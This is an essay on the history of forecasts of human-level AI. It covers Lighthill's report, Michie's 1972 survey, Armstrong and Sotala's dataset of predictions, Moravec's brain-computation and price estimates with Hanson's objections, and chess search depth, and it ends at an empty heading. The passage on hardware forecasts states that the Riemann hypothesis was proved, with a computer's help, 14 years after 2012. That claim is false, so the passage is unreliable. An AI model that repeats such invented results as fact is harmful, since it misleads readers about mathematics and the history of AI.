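Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, gave an example in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) of a problem that knowledge can solve and speed cannot. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A program that tries arrangements soon has too many to check if the board is made larger. But the missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one black square and one white, so the answer is no for a board of any even size. Another of his examples was DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds. One ether had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program used its stored knowledge of chemistry and a mass spectrum to reduce these to 22,366,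 and a further measurement reduced them to one.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and had developed many ways to limit it. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he instead attributed the failure of predictions that gave dates to some researchers' belief that a single general scheme, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, could handle any problem once it had the right knowledge. McCarthy thought they might have met their dates if they had been right about their schemes. He and Lighthill disagreed about the value of the field, but neither blamed the failures mainly on slow computers.

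#### What researchers told Lighthill to expect by 2000

In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill called "able and respected" were still making bold forecasts in letters to him. Some wrote that the possibilities for the 1980s included an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person. Others wrote of awe-inspiring possibilities if machine intelligence exceeded human intelligence by 2000. Calling these outcomes possible is weaker than saying they will happen. Lighthill does not name the writers or give their reasoning, and he may have picked the most extravagant letters. He suggested comparing such claims with the record of earlier ones.

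In *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever", and he expected AI to break up over the next 25 years. Work on practical automation would join engineering, work on the brain would join psychology and biology, and the general-purpose robots meant to connect the two kinds of work would keep disappointing people. He refused to speculate beyond 2000.

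By 1997 his general forecast had held up well. No general-purpose intelligence existed, and research on vision, speech and robots had largely split into separate fields. But he had been too pessimistic about particular tasks. Recognising handwritten characters had appeared to him "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques. He had also doubted that machine translation would become versatile enough to sell, but companies were selling it by then, though its quality was poor.

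### Michie's survey of 1972

Lighthill's correspondents were probably not typical. Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, who estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Most of them expected it to take much longer than Simon, Good or Minsky had predicted.

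Michie published the results only as a graph, and later readers have reported them differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25% for five possible answers, from 5 years to more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 29% chose 20 years or less, 31% chose 50 years and 40% chose more than 50, which is close to Muehlhauser's version.

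Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. She found that almost every later survey had a median of only thirty to forty years, so the researchers of 1972 were, if anything, less optimistic than their successors. Their median was still too early. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could converse on almost any subject but could not do the full range of mental tasks that adults can.

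The survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level machines in 2000 had to choose 1992 or 2022, and Grace suspects that some people rounded up. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie gave few details of the method and may not have run the poll himself. The respondents did not state how confident they were. Michie claimed little for the results and wrote that there was not yet any objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

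Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when particular products might appear in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), and described machines as "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought. By then the optimism of the late 1950s seems to have faded among most people in the field, although they are still remembered for it.

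### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a much larger collection of such forecasts to see whether they follow a pattern. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

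In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains how he reduced each prediction to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date. The collection includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he classed as non-expert and no longer stands by.

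Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away. That range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke isn't true.

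They had expected experts to do badly. People develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat often and that give them quick feedback. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades for feedback and will get it only once.

#### AI Impacts' re-analysis

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, later checked the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the group removed duplicates, survey results counted as single predictions, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. The group also added a few missing predictions, which left 65.

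They found that people writing before and after 2000 expected AI after similar lengths of time. The exceptions were six predictions made before 1980, which all gave times shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the early forecasters were not independent. Minsky, for example, wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The field's reputation for wild early optimism is therefore based on a handful of people. Michie's survey covered about ten times as many and found much less optimism.

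People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from those who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey results with public statements by similar people, and estimated that the dates in the statements were roughly a decade earlier. Three surveys gave clearly later dates than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, three gave similar dates, and one gave a date two years earlier. Despite this variation, it makes sense that public statements would give earlier dates, since someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it.

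#### What the sample can bear

The collection is good evidence that published dates disagree widely and that about twenty years is a popular answer, though the way the forecasts were coded may partly explain that popularity. If Armstrong treated "within fifty years" as a range, its midpoint of 25 years put it inside the cluster.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is weaker than Armstrong and Sotala suggest. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the difference of five percentage points has a margin of error of about twenty points. The comparison also concerns which dates people chose, not whether they were right, and most of those dates had not yet arrived. Experts and non-experts could choose equally distant dates for very different reasons.

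The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a prediction made in 1990 about 2030 could not be among the failures. The fifteen failed predictions were therefore bound to come mostly from people who wrote long ago or predicted an early date.

Armstrong and Sotala's most useful argument about hardware-based forecasts distinguishes "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Moore's law is their best example of grind. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in the year computers matched some property of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if AI needs no new insights, which the forecasters often failed to show.

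They chose the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight that nobody could date, and thought the problem's age hinted that a solution was not close. The proof came 14 years later, which supports their point about dates. But a computer helped produce it, so the line between laborious computation and insight may be less sharp than they thought. If enough computing can produce an insight, hardware trends may help to predict some insights.

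The 95 predictions cannot settle that question, because Armstrong and Sotala did not compare the accuracy of hardware-based forecasts with that of the others, and too few of the predicted dates had passed for a useful comparison. The median predicted date is 2030, so enough will soon have passed.

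## Moravec's estimates of when computers would match the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in unusual detail when computers would match the brain. Between 1976 and 1998 he published three estimates of how much computing a brain does and when people could afford that much. The first was badly wrong about prices. The other two were good hardware forecasts, but people still disagree about which date he gave for human-level AI.

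### The 1976 essay on raw power

As a student, Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera on bicycle wheels. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, the cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the camera's view, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again. Moravec decided that the computer was too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he compared AI research to building an aircraft with a weak engine. A designer with little power needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the designer can then improve the wing by trial and error.

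He also thought that intelligence could not be very hard to build, because it had evolved more than once. Octopuses evolved separately from mammals, yet one in a film worked out how to uncork a fishbowl to reach a lobster. Moravec associated near-human intelligence with a nervous system of about a hundred billion neurons. He accepted that people were therefore probably not the most intelligent animals, since elephants and whales have larger brains. Whales seem to be better evidence that a large brain alone is not enough for high intelligence.

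Moravec estimated in two ways that computers were about a million times too slow to match the brain. His first estimate was based on vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and he thought the visual part of the brain was deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced the shortfall to a factor of 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image.

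Moravec's second method used information theory. In each microsecond a PDP-10 could carry out any of about 2^27 different instructions, which gives 27 million bits a second. But a million instructions often produce the same result when run in a different order. Subtracting log₂(1,000,000!), or 18.5 million bits, for the possible orderings leaves 8.5 million bits a second. By his count the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to start or stop firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. That is nearly five million times the computer's rate, though Moravec gave the ratio as about a million.

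The price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put cheap processors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10. At the prices he forecast for 1986, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough by his estimate to match a person.

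Moravec's later table of computer prices shows that this forecast was wrong by a factor of about 600. A million PDP-10s amount to about 650,000 MIPS, so he had forecast 650 MIPS per $1,000, but the best value in the table for 1986 is about 1 MIPS per $1,000. Part of the error came from his starting price, which covered only a processor and memory bought in bulk. The Commodore PET, the best value among complete computers of 1977, gave a sixteenth as much computing per dollar as he had assumed. The rest of the error, a factor of nearly 40, arose because he expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, while they fell about 27-fold between 1977 and 1986.

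McCarthy, his supervisor, objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that even a billionfold increase in power might not be enough with the ideas then available, while existing computers might be enough if people programmed them well. He also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to demonstrate it slowly.

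This is a good objection to the idea that only speed was missing, because a slow computer with the right program gets the answer eventually. It is weaker against Moravec's point about trial and error, because a researcher who waits two days for each image can test fewer than 200 changes to a program in a year. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in computing power.

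Moravec soon used his hardware forecast to predict machine intelligence. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) outlined a way to achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In another early article, he expected the necessary computing power to be available at great cost within a decade and cheaply by the end of the century. The power required was about a million MIPS, but the fastest home computer in his table for 1997 had 350 MIPS.

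### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed to 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. He wrote that if the trend continued, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach this speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. The price of this much computing power would have to halve every 18 months to fall 10,000-fold in about twenty years.

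Ten years later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the estimate tenfold again and explained how he reached it. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robots already did a similar job. His calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image.
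2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which requires a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it does the work of about 100 million MIPS.

This comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron.

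Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of 100 million MIPS. First, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had about a thirtieth of this power when playing chess. Second, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, about the same ratio as in most computers. But Moravec assumed the figure of one byte and attributed the computers' ratio to what customers wanted, so the match is weak evidence about the brain's computing power.

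#### Is the retina a fair sample?

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS in a comment published with the paper. The retina is unusually regular and nearly flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. Sandberg also thought Moravec should have scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons rather than by volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, a smaller ratio than the one Moravec used. Sandberg concluded from this that the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too low, but the smaller ratio actually lowers it, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS.

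Sandberg's other estimate began with the cortex. Its 30 billion cells form columns of about 100 cells each, which he rounded to 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS. (Without rounding there are 3 × 10^8 columns, and the answer is nine times as high.)

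This is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but that is only 6.6 doublings. It delays the forecast by 6.6 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by about 13 years if it doubles every two.

Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He thought counting signals measured the brain's "fuss" instead of its results. When another commenter, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec pointed out one advantage of his method. He had compared what a whole retina achieves with what a program achieves, so his figure already included anything useful that happens inside the cells.

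Moravec's volumes look wrong. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. At the half-millimetre thickness he gave, the brain is about 2,700 times as large as the retina, so the same method gives 2.7 million MIPS, close to the estimate from counting neurons. The plausible estimates therefore run from about 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. Computers would take 13 years to improve by that factor of 10,000 at the faster rate of progress and 27 years at the slower.

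### A century of computing costs

To turn his estimate into a date, Moravec collected the price, speed and memory of calculating machines since the 1890s. The list starts with people working by hand, at about a hundred-millionth of a MIPS, and includes Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine. The table below shows the machine with the most computing per dollar in each of six years.

| Year | Best value in Moravec's list | MIPS per $1,000 (1997 dollars) | Doubling time since the row above |
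|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Steiger Millionaire calculator | 7 × 10^-11 | |
| 1939 | Zuse-2 | 4 × 10^-9 | 6.8 years |
| 1960 | DEC PDP-1 | 0.00018 | 1.4 years |
| 1980 | TRS-80 M3 | 0.02 | 2.9 years |
| 1990 | Dell 320LX | 3.5 | 1.3 years |
| 1997 | Gateway G6-200 | 119 | 1.4 years |

Moravec described a steady acceleration, with computing per dollar doubling every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His data clearly show that progress was much faster after 1940 than before, but the later acceleration depends on which machines one compares. If the Commodore 64 of 1982 replaces the TRS-80, the doubling time is 2.1 years from 1960 to 1982 and 1.7 years from 1982 to 1997.

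Moravec's forecast of the 2020s did not require the fastest rate of growth. Going from 119 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes 19.7 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, a $1,000 machine would match his estimate of the brain in 2017. If it doubled every 18 months, the machine would do so in 2026 or 2027, and if it doubled every two years, in 2036.

Moravec also answered engineers who expected progress to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, many articles warned that heat, stray atoms and the wavelength of light would soon prevent smaller ones. Laboratories already had solutions, which the industry paid to develop once it needed them. Similar warnings appeared in 1996 about features 0.1 micrometres wide. Moravec was right to expect progress to continue, but he also thought that a new kind of component based on quantum interference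 would gradually replace transistors, which chips still use.

### The "big freeze"

By 1998, the failure of the early AI forecasts was an obvious objection to Moravec's forecasts, because computers had improved enormously since 1960 and machines still could not think. Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been using the improved computers. He wrote that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, about enough to match an insect.

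Moravec (1998) explains in *Power and Presence* that the computing power available to each AI program stayed roughly the same from the mid-1960s to 1990 because budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing power. In the mid-1960s, researchers had access to $10 million computers, paid for by American defence budgets after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990, computers were so cheap that researchers no longer had to settle for slower ones, and the power available to AI programs rose to 500 MIPS by 1998.

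If this is right, the failures of Simon, Minsky and others are not evidence that machine intelligence fails to improve with computing power, because the computing power in their laboratories hardly grew. Moravec's own list of machines mostly supports him, but it does show some growth. The PDP-1 of 1960 had 0.12 MIPS, the PDP-10 of 1968 had 0.66 and the Sun-3 workstation of 1986 had about 2, a seventeenfold rise in 26 years. Researchers also had to share a PDP-10, which in 1976 Moravec thought cut each user's power by a factor of ten, while many later had a workstation to themselves. A researcher in 1986 may therefore have had about thirty times as much computing power as one in 1976. That increase is small compared with the growth in computing generally but not negligible, and Moravec does not say what it achieved.

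The freeze also cannot show that faster machines would have helped. Neither hardware nor ability changed much in that period, which fits Moravec's view but also McCarthy's, since researchers may have lacked both speed and ideas. The years after 1990, when AI programs did get faster machines, provide better evidence. Programs that read printed text improved as computers went from 10 to 100 MIPS. Robot vehicles, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, drove across the country. In 1992 a program called Sphinx II understood continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words, using little more than 100 MIPS.

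Methods changed in the same years, however. Older reading programs used rules that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones learned from examples. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec argued that learning became worthwhile only because faster machines could adjust more settings than programmers could. That is plausible, but if he is right, the gains came from hardware, methods and data together, and we cannot tell from his examples how much each contributed.

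### Hanson's two objections

Robin Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, found the argument promising but asked Moravec whose computer he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders would speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the most powerful machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had not shown that this machine's speed stayed at 1 MIPS, and some researchers had used far more powerful machines before 1990.

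Moravec answered that such machines had been of little use. A few AI laboratories owned a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but the processors communicated slowly. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, the equivalent of two of his desktop workstations. Dismissing 99% of AI groups and giving their computers to the rest would have multiplied each remaining group's computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of progress. But he expected the field to lose 90% of its funding in the resulting dispute. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic this would still be worthwhile, since 1% of the researchers would share 10% of the money.

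Moravec then built a simple model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. A thousand researchers, each with one computer, cost $200 million a year and succeed in about year 20. With fewer researchers, each gets a larger share of the computing, and every doubling of that share saves a year.

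| Researchers | Computing for each, relative to the first row | Doublings saved | Year of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 | 14 |

Moravec redistributed only the computing budget, not the dismissed researchers' salaries. Spending the salaries on computing too would give 500 researchers three times the original computing each, 125 researchers 15 times and 10 researchers 199 times. With prices halving every year, waiting would still achieve more than almost any amount of money, and the extra spending would bring success at most a year earlier.

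The model leaves out the difficulty of finding the right programs, which Moravec discussed but did not quantify. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, because discoveries depend on luck, which requires "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that a complete model would have to state how many trials AI needs and how researchers and computing affect the number of trials per year. Without those terms, and if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody could fill in those numbers in 1998, so the model shows how to trade money for time but is not evidence for year 20.

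Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed limited by speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, such as common sense, where a program can use only what somebody has told it and faster computers would not necessarily help.

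Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence, he said, is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. His reply answers the charge that he ignored knowledge, but he concedes Hanson's point, because speed alone does not supply that knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec said that computer power was the "pacing factor" under current circumstances and that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had vastly more of it. He hoped that companies selling robots would gather the missing data. He conceded a little more in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), where he wrote that the belief that existing hardware was enough could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing".

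### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In his comment on Moravec's paper, Włodzisław Duch, who studied computational intelligence at a Polish university, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, in which engineers had built very fast hardware for AI. The project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, he wrote, and "not much came out of it". An inference is one step of deduction, such as concluding that a wren has feathers because wrens are birds and birds have feathers.

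Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The ministry planned to build computers with many processors working in parallel that would make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines. The planners hoped that these computers would understand speech, translate between languages and answer questions from large stores of expert knowledge. By 1992 the engineers had built machines with hundreds of processors that roughly reached the bottom of the planned range, but the project produced no machine that conversed or translated as the planners had hoped.

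This is evidence against the claim that ability rises in step with hardware, at least for programs that reason from rules, but it is not strong evidence against Moravec's estimate of the hardware needed. One inference was usually reckoned to take 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so 100 million inferences a second equals 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS, at most a thousandth of his figure for the brain. Moravec made a similar point to Duch. He said that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had worked with computers that fell short by a factor of 100 million.

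The comparison with Sphinx II fits his view less well. In the same year as the project's final machines, Sphinx II recognised continuous speech with about a hundredth of their computing power, because it learned from recordings instead of reasoning from rules. Duch concluded that intelligence requires both speed and the right structure, and these two results support that conclusion.

### Were the hardware forecasts right?

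Moravec counted instructions, but manufacturers now advertise floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. To convert between the two, Grace (2015) used a formula that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers, in which millions of floating-point operations per second equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. The formula gives about 30 trillion floating-point operations per second for Moravec's 100 million MIPS. The table makes the stricter assumption that one operation equals one instruction.

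| Forecast made in | Computing needed | Price | Predicted date | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 650,000 MIPS | $1 million | 1986 | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $1,000 | By 2030 | 2020 at the latest |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | 2020s | 2025, for a graphics card alone |

Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast of 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 "remarkably accurate", and if anything it was too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers into a supercomputer that did 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million. In 2020 Sony and Microsoft sold slightly more powerful game consoles for $499. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025, can do up to about 105 trillion operations a second. Its list price was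 $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the computer needed to run it.

If only general-purpose processors are counted, the 1998 forecast had not come true by about 2020. A good desktop processor of that time ran several hundred thousand MIPS on a common benchmark, less than a hundredth of the 100 million in the forecast. The graphics card reaches its higher figure by doing the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, and it is much slower at programs that cannot work that way. Moravec's estimate began with detecting edges in images, for which graphics chips are ideal, so it seems fair to count them. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the paper, had suggested that specialised chips might reach human level before general-purpose ones. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example but thought that its advantage "may be fleeting".

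Moravec's forecast for memory was wrong, at least for fast memory. He estimated that a computer would need 100 million megabytes to match the brain, and the RTX 5090 has 32,000. Computers have not kept to the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS that he thought had held throughout their history.

Moravec later lost some confidence in his schedule. Grace notes that by 2009 he believed the cost of computing had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he expected home computers to take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. Grace found no evidence of a slowdown. In 2015 computing cost about $3 per billion floating-point operations per second, while Moravec's old graph, extended to that year, implied about $1.

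Grace also questioned why the machine had to cost only $1,000. Moravec thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so plentiful. But a $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, far less than any worker it might replace. Grace thought that a machine doing the work of someone paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million, and by that standard the hardware should have been affordable more than a decade earlier. She calculated that, at 2015 prices, anyone could rent computing power equal to Moravec's estimate for the brain for about $3 an hour. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if hardware had been all that mattered.

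No program in 2015 could do most of what a person does, so at least one of three things was true: the estimate was too low, nobody had developed the necessary programs, or running a mind takes much less computing than creating one. Moravec partly foresaw the third. In 1998 he expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. Even a computer with a thousand times his estimate of the brain's computing power would have needed about 12 years to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test.

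### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010 or 2028?

In December 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a fictional dialogue criticising forecasts based on the brain, in which an imaginary Moravec of 1988 projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In February 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the claim as fact, saying that Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010. If Moravec did predict this, he was wrong.

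Other readers objected that 2010 was a date for hardware. *Mind Children* gives 2010 as the date when a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike mind, and 2030 as the date when a personal computer would. These readers pointed to another passage, which puts "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, but they disagreed about whether the phrase meant intelligent machines or only computers as powerful as a brain. The book also predicts that machines will surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

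In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer reminded Moravec that his 1988 book had put human-level robots forty years away. The interviewer asked why they were still forty years away ten years later, and whether they would be like fusion power, always thirty years in the future. Moravec did not dispute the date. He advised patience and joked that fusion now seemed only ten years away. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he had told *Wired* in 1995 that robots could be as smart as people by 2040.

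Still, Moravec did not always keep his hardware and intelligence forecasts apart. In April 1998, he told a commenter on his paper that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020", roughly when he expected the hardware to become cheap. He usually allowed more time for the programs, planning four decades of robot development that would roughly follow the evolution of vertebrates. He expected robots as capable as lizards by 2010. That stage was already late, since *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) had forecast enough power for reptile-like machines within a decade.

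Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec brought forward his date for cheap hardware from 2030 to the 2020s, but pushed back his date for human-level robots from about 2028 to about 2040. His earlier forecast, made in 1978 for the "next decade", is the one that plainly failed, but people arguing about 2010 have largely overlooked it.

In the interview that Huxiu describes, the 77-year-old Moravec said that AI was more or less on schedule and would not take much longer. He added that his robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. He admitted that he had made a large mistake in expecting programmers to design an advanced AI's abilities module by module and in not taking neural networks seriously, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. Neural networks had seemed to him to imitate a structure that nobody understood,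 and he was astonished when they passed the Turing test.

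## Chess and Go as tests of forecasting from computer speed

Hanson complained that Moravec had chosen subjects in which progress followed computer speed, and chess was the clearest example. Programmers measured how much stronger a chess program became on a faster machine, and some used the result to estimate when a machine would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in May 1997, within about five years of their estimates. Programs were much weaker at the board game Go, and nobody in 1997 had a comparable measurement for it. One scientist guessed that a machine would need a hundred years to win at Go, which was about eighty years too long.

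### How speed becomes playing strength

A chess program generates its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, mainly by counting pieces, and works backwards to find the move with the best outcome against good replies. Each half-move (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of legal moves in a typical position. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six. With pruning, once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move.

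Searching one half-move deeper therefore requires a computer that is about six times as fast, and a tenfold gain in speed adds only 1.3 half-moves. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would cancel out the advantage of more powerful computers. In chess it didn't, because each extra half-move made programs much stronger.

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score 75%, counting a draw as half a win. An average tournament player is rated about 1,500, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, reached about 2,900 on the scale that Hsu's team used. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra half-move a program searched ahead added about 200 points to its rating. If computer speed doubles every two years, a program can search a half-move further about every five years, which adds nearly 40 points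 a year. Exponential growth in speed therefore produces steady growth in rating, which is easy to extrapolate.

### Belle's matches against itself

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured the value of looking an extra half-move ahead using Belle, a chess machine he built with Joe Condon. He played copies of Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. By 1980 Belle could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

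In the first experiment, each copy played twenty games against a copy that searched one half-move deeper. The copy that searched three half-moves scored 4 points out of 20 against the one that searched four, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. The copy that searched four scored 5.5 against the one that searched five, a gap of about 170. Thompson then matched every depth from four to nine against every other, again for twenty games per pair.

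*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports an overall gain of about 200 points per half-move for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000 points and seven half-moves, the gain was smaller. Twenty games are too few to measure a gap precisely, because a score of 4 out of 20 could plausibly come from a true difference of anywhere from about 60 to 420 points. But a later experiment with the program Houdini 3 shows the same decline much more clearly. Doubling the number of positions Houdini examined per move added about 300 points when it started from 2,000 positions, but only 79 when it started from 2 million.

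In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 half-moves could compete for the world title. He called the calculation "fake-y" because he could see that the gains from deeper search would eventually level off but couldn't tell where. The estimate was still good, as Deep Blue searched about 12 half-moves in a typical position, and further when one side had few good replies.

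### Dating the champion's defeat

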